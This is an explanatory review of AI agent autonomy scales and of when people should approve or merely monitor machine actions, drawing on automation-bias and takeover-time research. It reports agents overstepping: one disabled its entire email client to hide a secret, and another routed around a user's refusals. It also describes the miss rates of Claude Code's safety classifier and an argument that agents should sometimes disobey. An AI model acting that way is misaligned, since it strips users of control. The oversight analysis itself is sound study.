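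*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a less resource-intensive method, which scores the code that runs an agent for its impact and the oversight it allows, without running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how users and agents interact. Their objection is strongest for agents with adjustable permissions, because the code shows which settings exist but not which ones users choose.

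### Recognising when to hand back control

Mirsky's example of level 0 on her scale is a factory arm that repeats fixed motions even when the part is missing. A robot vacuum is at level 2 because it cleans a room by itself but needs human input to avoid new obstacles or to resume after a pause. Level 3 differs from level 2 in that the agent judges for itself when to return control to a person. A level 4 agent, such as a robot that manages the stock in a fenced warehouse, works continuously within set limits, and a person can override it. A level 5 agent has no such limits, and her example is a digital agronomist that runs a farm from planting to harvest without oversight.

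In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) applied this scale to six agents that they ran for two weeks. They built the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, unrestricted command-line access, email and chat, and it could rewrite its own operating instructions. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

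Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents appeared to operate at level 2. They sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. Level 3 requires an agent to monitor its own limits and initiate the handover, so getting stuck and waiting for help is not enough. One agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. A level 3 agent would have told its owner that it could not delete the message.

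Mirsky is a co-author of the paper, so the rating probably reflects what she intended the scale to measure. The evidence is still mixed, because the agents sometimes deferred to people by passing suspicious emails to their owners, and they often asked for detailed instructions even after being told to act autonomously. The rating therefore depends on the word "reliably", and the paper doesn't report how often the agents handed over control correctly, which would show how far below level 3 they were.

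The agents were rated level 2, the same as a robot vacuum, although they could delete files and send email, and some had administrator rights. The low rating is a warning, because it means that the agents could not be trusted to notice their own mistakes. An organisation that took "level 2" to mean limited freedom would wrongly conclude that the risk was low.

An agent that can judge its own competence might also use that judgment to take control from a person. Mirsky argues that artificial teammates should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into traffic. At level 3, her disobedient agent takes over for a limited time in situations where it can outperform people.

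### How much accountability an organisation accepts

Zheng and colleagues set an agent's permitted level by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. At A1, a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time. At A2, the agent only advises. At A3, it carries out multi-step tasks under supervision. At A4, people set the goals and constraints in advance but do not approve individual steps. At A5, people set only the policies within which the agent makes its own decisions. The informal names for the levels run from "hands on" to "mind off".

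A reviewer first rates what the system can do, which sets the highest level it could be allowed, and then judges whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, the reviewer considers a lower level. A system whose risk is unacceptable even at A1 needs a redesign. ExxonMobil's data-repair system is capable of A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data downstream.

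The levels also help locate the cause of a failure. At A3, the fault is usually in how the task was carried out. At A4, it is more likely to be in the goals or constraints that people specified, and at A5, in the organisation's policies and governance. But the organisation assesses its own readiness, and outsiders who could be harmed by a mistake have no formal say in the level it chooses.

A3 also covers very different arrangements. Zheng and colleagues require that actions at this level have human approval, be reversible, or have other safeguards that limit the damage. An A3 agent may therefore act without any human approval if its actions are reversible, while a person approves everything another A3 agent does.

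### Reversibility as a property of the action

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep approval and reversibility on separate scales. Their autonomy scale uses the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, who had already distinguished autonomy from agency. A program that does calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency, because it can do nothing else. Safin and Balta define agency as what a system can perceive and affect, and give it five levels:

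- At level 1 the system only reasons about material that someone supplies.
- At level 2 it can use safe local tools, such as a checker for missing fields in a form.
- At level 3 it can read external sources but not change them.
- At level 4 it can make external changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
- At level 5 it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments, final submissions and updates to official records.

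An action is equally hard to undo whoever authorised it. A manager's signature on a payment, for example, does not make the money easier to recover. Designers can make an agent's actions more reversible only by changing the actions themselves, for instance by having the agent write to a draft that someone later commits to the official record. They can also build limits into a tool so that it rejects forbidden requests regardless of the model's output.

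Safin and Balta argue that the two scales constrain each other. People have fewer chances to correct mistakes when an agent is more autonomous, so its designer should limit what it can affect. They graph this relationship as curves but concede that the curves are qualitative and need empirical work.

Reversibility is also hard to judge. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body uses an agent to classify incoming documents and email them to the responsible department. At first a person checked every item, but as misdirected items became rarer, the designers sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. Safin and Balta rate the emails as reversible, partly because the recipients can catch errors. But forwarding a misdirected document to the right department doesn't undo the disclosure of any personal information in it.

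### One coding agent on four scales

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software in which coding agents help people write and run scientific workflows, and it has three settings. On "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies. On "approve", the default, it freely edits files in the user's workflow and data directories but must ask before changing files elsewhere or submitting a workflow. On "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. Applying the definitions to the last two settings gives these ratings:

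| Scale | Approve (default) | Autopilot | What the rating depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| User roles, 1 to 5 | 4 | Between 4 and 5, if the user can still send corrections | What the user does |
| Mirsky's levels, 0 to 5 | 2, because fixed rules trigger the requests | 2, unless the agent can tell when it needs help | Whether the agent recognises its limits |
| Allowed autonomy, A1 to A5 | A3 | A4 | Supervision and the accountability accepted |
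| Autonomy on the two-scale model, 1 to 5 | 4 | 5 | How much people are involved |
| Agency on the two-scale model, 1 to 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | What the agent can affect and the cost of undoing it |

The two scales based on user roles place autopilot at different levels because Safin and Balta changed the top level when they adapted Feng and colleagues' scale. The observer can intervene in Safin and Balta's version but has only an off-switch in the original.

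Mirsky's scale gives the least certain result. If her level 4 describes what an agent is allowed to do, an agent on autopilot that a person can override belongs there. Shapira and colleagues read the scale as partly a measure of competence, which keeps the agent at level 2 until it learns to recognise its limits.

The agency rating is the same in both settings because the agent can submit workflows in both. If the project keeps old versions of its files, the user can restore an edited file. But a submitted workflow may use hours of computing time that nobody can get back, even if the user approved it, which is a reason to choose level 5.

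Different changes also raise the ratings on different scales. Switching to autopilot raises the ratings for user roles, allowed autonomy and the autonomy half of the two-scale model. Connecting the agent to a system that makes payments would raise its agency even if the user still approved every action. A model that was better at detecting its own mistakes might raise only Mirsky's rating. Someone deciding whether to leave the agent running overnight should look first at its agency, because nobody will be there to correct it until morning.

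### How much autonomy users grant

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that experienced users of Claude Code were more likely to let it run without any manual approval. A summary on the jc-aiwiki website puts the rate of automatic approval at about 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% for those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step but intervene more often when something seems unusual. This is a shift from being in the loop towards being on the loop.

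Growing trust may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic noted that users had to approve each action by default, so some may have taken a while to adjust the settings to their preference. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. The median stretch of independent work lasted about 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

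Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about five for users who knew little about the task and twelve for experts, so people who knew more about the work delegated more at a time. A language model classified the decisions from the transcripts, and the study excluded non-interactive use, where people probably grant more autonomy.

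These users do not fit neatly into one of the five roles. They kept most of the planning, like operators or collaborators, but left most of the execution to the agent, like approvers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar division in refusals, with users rejecting 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to perform individual actions. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The gap does suggest that users influence the agent more when they review its plan than when they approve its actions one by one.

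By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives one reason: approving commands individually can mean answering hundreds of requests in a session. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports it analyses about agents and users' files, but such reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

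On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic justified the change partly with its own tests, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to go back to approving actions manually.

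None of the four scales has a place for this arrangement, in which a classifier, rather than the user or the agent, checks every action. Control can also return to the user after enough actions are blocked, whether or not the agent has recognised that it needs help, so this fallback would not qualify the agent for Mirsky's level 3. Because the classifier considers whether an action is reversible, the user's role can change from one command to the next. She may be an observer while the agent runs its tests, then an approver when it tries to delete a database.

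## What is gained and lost by keeping a person in the loop or on it?

Whether a person should approve a machine's actions, watch them or do neither depends on what the person is there for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a person in the loop. The last column of the table below applies these roles to the hospital pharmacy.

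| Role | What the person is there to do | What a pharmacist would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuitable for the case | Time to find the fault and power to change the order |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A stop button and the skill to fill orders by hand |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the result | Insight into how the robot chose, but no power to change it |
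| Dignitary | Ensure that a person, not only a machine, deals with someone's case | Attention to the individual patient |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Real authority, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Only her presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Only her ordinary human pace |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Only her presence |
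| Interface | Help people deal with the system | The ability to translate between patients and the software |

A design that serves one role can fail another. A pharmacist who reads the night's log and explains the robot's choices to families serves the justificatory role, but she reads the log too late to stop a wrong dose. If she has to approve an order every few seconds, the hospital has someone to blame, but she can correct hardly any mistakes. Slowing a machine down helps when its speed is the danger, but it harms a patient waiting for a painkiller.

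The roles also conflict with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues suggest that society might keep judges in charge of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, because a defendant has a claim to reasons and to respect. That reason for human control doesn't apply when an automated air defence system intercepts a missile. The Social Science Research Council describes the human-in-the-loop provisions in recent American bills as protecting workers who might lose their jobs. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but supporters of such rules often present them as a way to catch errors, and if errors were the only concern, legislators could require a better algorithm instead.

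Correcting the machine's errors is the most common reason given for keeping a person involved, and the easiest to test. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud and, if they did not answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, the error rate was 44%. The reviewers may not account for the whole difference, since they may have seen different cases, and an error rate of 44% is still very bad.

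### When approval of every action pays

For the corrective role, having a person approve every action is worthwhile if

p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·B

Here p is the machine's error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and H is the harm from an error that gets through. On the other side, c is the cost of the reviewer's time for one review, f is the share of good actions the reviewer wrongly stops, and B is the loss from each of those stops. The left side is the average harm a review prevents. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the average loss from stopping good actions.

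This reasoning is older than AI agents. Sheridan and Parasuraman used the same elements in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If the software is right with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c and a reviewed item is still wrong with probability r, then review is worthwhile when q < 1 − r − c/L. Setting p = 1 − q and replacing r with p(1 − d), the probability of an error that the reviewer misses, gives p·d·L > c. This is the condition above without the term for wrongly stopped actions.

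Suppose, using invented figures, that the pharmacy robot handles 1,000 orders a day and gets five of them (0.5%) wrong. Each review takes a pharmacist 30 seconds and costs €0.50. She wrongly stops 1% of the good orders, and each of these stops costs €20 in delay and repeated work. An error that reaches a patient does €1,000 of harm on average.

| Per day | She catches 80% of errors | She catches 30% |
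|---|---|---|
| Time spent on review | 8.3 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Errors that pass | 1 | 3.5 |
| Harm prevented | €4,000 | €1,500 |
| Cost of review and wrong stops | About €700 | About €700 |
| Harm per error at which review breaks even | About €175 | About €470 |

Approval is worth its cost in both columns, but it takes more than a full shift, even with no breaks or other duties. If the same robot delivered bed linen and a wrong delivery cost €50, approval would cost €0.70 per order and prevent at most €0.20 of harm.

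The second column also shows that a review can be worth its cost and still leave the pharmacy unsafe, because the inequality only compares review with no review. Whatever the result, 3.5 wrong medicines a day may be intolerable. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore adds a maximum rate for each critical type of error and a limit on the reviewers' workload. If no arrangement meets all the limits, the system does not qualify for automatic processing. The paper also advises against putting a price on harm without evidence for the figure. Pricing harm is difficult in a hospital, where an average of €1,000 could combine many harmless mix-ups with a rare death.

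The value of d depends partly on what the reviewer can see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports on agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Experiments are needed to measure how much people catch in practice, and d may well fall as the number of requests grows.

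Catching an error does not always prevent the harm. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests from an agent. The agent then continued by another route, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had set.

More checking catches more errors, but not in proportion to the time it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with planted errors. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking everything saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective. The reviewer mostly checked either nothing or everything, and switched between the two near that threshold. A human reviewer may behave differently, but a quick look at the most suspicious part of an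 order is probably the most efficient part of any review.

Wrongly stopping a good order is easy to overlook because the delay causes no visible injury. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured such false alarms in AI systems that check other systems' work. Giving the overseers a detailed record of how the work was done cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of good and flawed items, the detailed record is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

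The automated classifier that checks actions in Claude Code involves the opposite choice. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first filter blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check of whatever the filter blocks reduces wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%, measured on only 52 dangerous actions. A blocked agent can usually try another way, so B is small for a single block, which seems to favour the stricter first filter. But B grows with the number of stops, because the session returns to the user after twenty blocks. At a rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions.

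The inequality also treats each action separately, but one bad action can corrupt the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm of an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that go unreviewed. In its example, the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, so by the inequality alone, no action is worth reviewing. When errors spread, reviewing about a fifth of the actions minimizes the combined cost of harm and review. The exact share depends on an assumed rate of spread, but it is plausible that spreading errors make more review worthwhile for any agent that builds on its own earlier work.

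Finally, review can take so much work that a machine is no longer worth having. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool under full review is worthwhile when checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as when software copies fields from a form, but not when checking takes nearly as long as deciding. If a pharmacist needs four minutes to fill an order by hand, a 30-second review still saves her most of that time. If she has to reconstruct the whole prescription to check it, she saves little or no time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that managers should count supervision as work, because most of the developers it studied found supervising coding agents demanding even when their workload fell.

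### When there is time to step in

A person on the loop does not hold up good actions, but can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to irreversible harm

MITRE's *Lessons Lost* credits a similar division to Curry and Gai, who in 1976 split the response to a system failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. A stop button shortens only the correction, and an operator with a wrong idea of how the system works can fail at any of the three stages.

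The condition is easy to meet in a slow process. Suppose the pharmacy robot packs the wrong medicine and a nurse will give it to the patient in 40 minutes. The pharmacist checks her screen every 10 minutes, then needs 4 minutes to compare the order with the patient's record and 1 minute to call the ward. Even if the error occurs just after a check, she finishes within 15 minutes. If she has other work and checks only once an hour, she may need 65 minutes, by which time the patient has taken the medicine. Whether she has control therefore depends on the hospital's staffing, since the robot and the button are the same in both cases.

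These times also have to hold for difficult failures and busy days. An average of 15 minutes would offer little assurance if one failure in ten took an hour to understand. Slow failures can also go unnoticed. If a robot's scale drifts a little each day, the pharmacist may have weeks to respond but see no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

In high-frequency trading, software can place an order before a person has read the previous one, so a trader with a stop button can only limit how long the losses continue. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could require human approval of individual trades. That would put a person back in the loop with time to decide, but the firm would lose the speed it bought the software for. They also write that Tesla's driver assistance hands control back milliseconds before a crash. A driver who was not already watching the road has no time to notice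 the danger or steer, even though she is formally in control at the moment of impact.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that if there is less time than a competent reviewer needs, the action should not wait for review. Designers should instead set limits in advance on what the machine may do. Trading software, for example, could shut itself down once its losses reach a set maximum.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people need to supervise AI agents while they run, because reviewing the output misses some errors and no test beforehand can cover every sequence of actions. This supervision works during the slow parts of a job, such as an hour spent on a report, but a fast action in the same job, such as a deletion that takes a second, needs approval beforehand.

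### Designs in between

Most organisations have options besides having a person approve everything or only watch. The table compares some other designs for the pharmacy, using the earlier invented figures and assuming that the pharmacist catches 80% of the errors in the orders she reviews. Without any review, five wrong orders a day would get through.

| Design | Speed | Labour per day | Wrong orders that pass |
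|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every order | Every order waits for her | 8.3 hours | 1 |
| Approval of the riskiest 100 orders | Those 100 wait | 50 minutes | 1.8, if they include four of the five errors |
| Random sample of 50 orders before delivery | Those 50 wait | 25 minutes | 4.8 on average |
| 30-minute delay, during which anyone can cancel | Every order is half an hour later | Little, unless someone raises a doubt | Up to 5, depending on who notices |
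| Autonomy that changes with the situation | Fast on ordinary days | From nearly nothing to 8.3 hours | Between 1 and 5, depending on when it changes |

#### Approval above a risk threshold

Reviewing only the 100 riskiest orders saves nine-tenths of the labour but lets 0.8 more errors through. The other 900 orders contain one error, and reviewing them is still slightly worthwhile, because each review prevents €0.89 of harm on average and costs €0.70. But if reading all 1,000 orders tires the pharmacist so much that she catches only 30% of errors, 3.5 get through. She would then protect patients better by reviewing only the riskiest orders, which lets 1.8 through.

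For AI agents, the threshold for asking a person usually depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents work together, asks for approval before submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase, but not before an ordinary web search, and it is supposed to ask when in doubt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier in which the agent acts and notifies the user without waiting for approval, for instance after saving an email as a draft. It also suggests that the software could learn to stop asking about actions the user always approves. This is risky because repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes.

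When a machine sorts cases into yes and no, human reviewers can decide the uncertain ones in between. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the two boundaries of this middle band from the costs of each kind of mistake and of a manual review. If review costs too much, the band disappears and no cases go to reviewers. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) starts from the number of cases the staff can handle and chooses the boundaries that give the most correct decisions within that limit.

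Both approaches need a machine whose confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed most of the difference in labour.

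A threshold also means that nobody reviews the errors the risk score misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food assistance. When the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 27. When the AI flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25.

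#### Sampling

A random sample covers the blind spot but directly prevents very little harm. It is meant to measure the machine's error rate. With 50 orders a day, the pharmacist would find an error about every five days, and a sudden increase would show that something had changed.

Showing that serious errors are rare requires checking many cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that a reviewer needs to check at least 2,995 independent cases, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.1%. At 50 orders a day, that is 60 days without an error. The reviewer needs more cases if they resemble each other, as repeat prescriptions for one patient do.

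The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting known errors to measure how many she catches, and comparing how often she overrides the machine with how often it is wrong. If the robot gets 0.5% of orders wrong and she has approved all of the last 5,000, she has almost certainly missed some errors.

#### Delay and undo

Delaying an action increases the right side of the time condition. The pharmacy could keep each dose in a locked drawer for half an hour, just as an agent's draft waits until someone commits it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints and rollback so that developers can undo unwanted effects instead of having to catch every problem beforehand.

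This takes little staff time but works only if something prompts a person to look. The delay also applies to the 995 correct orders, so the hospital would need to exempt orders for urgent medicines and have a pharmacist approve them. Some actions cannot be undone. Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored code as reversible, but not a control command that an agent sends to a chemical plant.

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose bringing a person in only on appeal. The people affected must then find the errors themselves, which they may be well placed to do, since a claimant knows what she earned. But Michigan's system sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and treated a lack of response as grounds to start collecting. Review on appeal needs a notice that reaches the person and a delay before the harm begins.

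#### Autonomy that rises and falls

A hospital could let the robot work alone on ordinary orders and require approval after a software update, for a new medicine, or when sample checks find two errors in a week. Safin and Balta distinguish fixed checkpoints, where the machine always stops, from escalation, where the agent stops when it determines that it should not continue. An auditor can see in advance where the checkpoints are. Escalation wastes less time on easy cases, but it depends on the agent detecting the hard ones, and people lose trust in the agent if its requests are too frequent or too vague.

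Varying autonomy makes staffing hard to plan. On most days the pharmacist has almost nothing to review, and then a fault sends all 1,000 orders to her at once. A hospital staffed for ordinary days will not have the 8.3 hours of attention needed to review them, and the pharmacist will have had little recent practice.

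## How well do people supervise machines?

Having a person approve a machine's actions is worthwhile only if that person catches enough of the machine's errors. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to expect that even conscientious people will often miss errors. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to any machine that runs by itself until something goes wrong.

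### What automation leaves to the operator

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a typical plant, that means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Bainbridge argued that both jobs are harder for someone who no longer runs the plant by hand.

An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who ran the plant well years ago but has only watched a screen since may now perform like a beginner. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. They may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

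Knowledge fades in the same way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. A pharmacist who used to choose substitutes herself knows which ones cause trouble on which wards. Her successor, who has only approved a robot's choices, may have learned the same facts in a classroom but never used them. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

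Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what is going on. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once must make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

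The last difficulty would remain even if the operator never tired. A company installs an automatic controller because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then asks a person to check that its decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Human judgment is a poor standard for checking those decisions if the company bought the machine because that judgment was not good enough for the job.

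This is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A pharmacist can see that a label names the wrong patient without knowing how the robot schedules its overnight work. Bainbridge's half-hour limit also concerns watching screens on which almost nothing happens, so it fits a person on the loop, who waits for a rare fault, better than a person in the loop, who always has another order to approve.

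### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means that people check a machine less because it usually works. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency and automation bias mainly by how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and automation bias persisted in teams and after training or instructions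 to be careful.

The explanation makes complacency look less like laziness. A pharmacist whose robot gets 99.5% of orders right has good reason to answer a ringing phone instead of checking the robot's work. Her choice is usually sensible, but it is harmful on the few occasions when the robot is wrong. Her attention is limited, and telling her to be more careful does not increase it.

Because of complacency, improving a machine may increase safety less than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose the pharmacy robot makes five errors a day and the pharmacist catches 80% of them, so one gets through. The manufacturer then halves the errors, but she comes to trust the robot more and her catch rate falls to 60%, so one error a day still gets through. These figures are invented, and the effect could be smaller or larger, but anyone who assumes that the catch rate will stay the same after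 a machine improves will probably overestimate the gain in safety.

People seem to supervise a machine less well when its reliability is constant, because they have few reminders to check it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer simulation of an operator that reproduces several results from earlier experiments, including that complacency depends on whether the automation's reliability varies or stays constant, and on how complex the task is.

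### Performance before and after a breakdown

If Bainbridge is right, more automation will improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers tested this by pooling 18 experiments from 1990 onwards, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later function, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or if it did more within the same function. They then calculated the correlation between the ranking by automation and the ranking by results. A correlation of +1 means that every increase in automation went with an increase in the measured result, and −1 means that every increase went with a decrease.

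| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

The most consistent finding is that automation helps in normal operation. Only five of the nine experiments found that it does harm after a breakdown. Five experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain. Researchers call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

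The effect was much stronger in the six experiments that compared a machine that only analyses information with one that also recommends or chooses an action, with correlations of +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is tentative because only two of those experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Still, the result makes sense. A pharmacist who sees a list of allergies and stock levels has to work out which substitute to send. If the robot proposes one, she can approve it without going through the reasoning, and she will be less prepared when the robot stops working.

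The pooled experiments showed no level below which automation could be increased without drawbacks. These figures therefore weaken the case for a popular compromise, choosing a medium level of automation in the hope of getting most of the benefits with few of the drawbacks. They support a narrower recommendation, that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a breakdown would be dangerous and they would have to continue by hand.

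The correlations show the direction and consistency of the effects, but not their size. A hospital cannot use a correlation of −0.34 to work out how many more wrong doses it would have on the day after a software failure. The researchers also ranked results by whether a difference was statistically significant, so a large effect in a small experiment can be counted as no effect.

### Seconds to take over a car

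Driving offers better measurements, because a level 3 car asks the driver to take over and researchers can time the response. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of cars at level 2 or above, with 4,556 participants. Take-over time runs from the car's request or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies produced 520 average times, each for one group of people under one set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

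Pairs of conditions within the same study show what makes a difference:

| Comparison | Effect on the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver is holding a device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Driver had closed eyes beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic is present | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Driver is reading or watching something, hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Car requests the takeover, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds shorter |
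| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The rows for closed eyes, traffic and type of signal are each based on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. Using a handheld phone delayed people far more than watching a film on a fixed screen, which suggests that much of the delay comes from putting the phone down.

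Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had more time available. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took almost 20 seconds on average. They could probably have responded faster but saw no reason to, so a long takeover time can be a sign of good design. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

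A short takeover time may be a bad sign. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, explain that studies usually stop timing once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake past 10% of its travel. A frightened driver can do that without knowing what is in the next lane. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, likewise caution that the pooled figures measure how long people took, not how well they drove afterwards.

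Liang and colleagues compared how long drivers took to respond with how much warning experimenters recommended. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended warning included a further 6 seconds. This suggests that most of the time a driver needs comes after their hands are back on the wheel. Experiments commonly give 7 seconds of warning, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 230 metres. One early study that used this figure found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. More warning stops helping at some point, because drivers may mistake a request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it if it comes long before anything seems wrong.

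Average takeover times also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Most drivers take close to the average time, but a minority take far longer. Martens and Zhang describe collisions as outliers in this distribution. In the pooled studies, conditions that raised the average also made the times more varied, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A manufacturer that allows the average time plus a second or two therefore gives slow drivers too little time, and this affects more drivers in conditions where takeovers are slower.

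At level 2 the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, but it is unclear whether people do. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, and others did not. Some studies found that workload differed from ordinary driving, and others found no difference.

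### When the machine is better than its supervisor

In these experiments the machine breaks down and the person has to take over. When a machine gives advice instead, its errors are harder to spot, because a wrong diagnosis or risk score looks just like a right one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system and compared each pair with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two.

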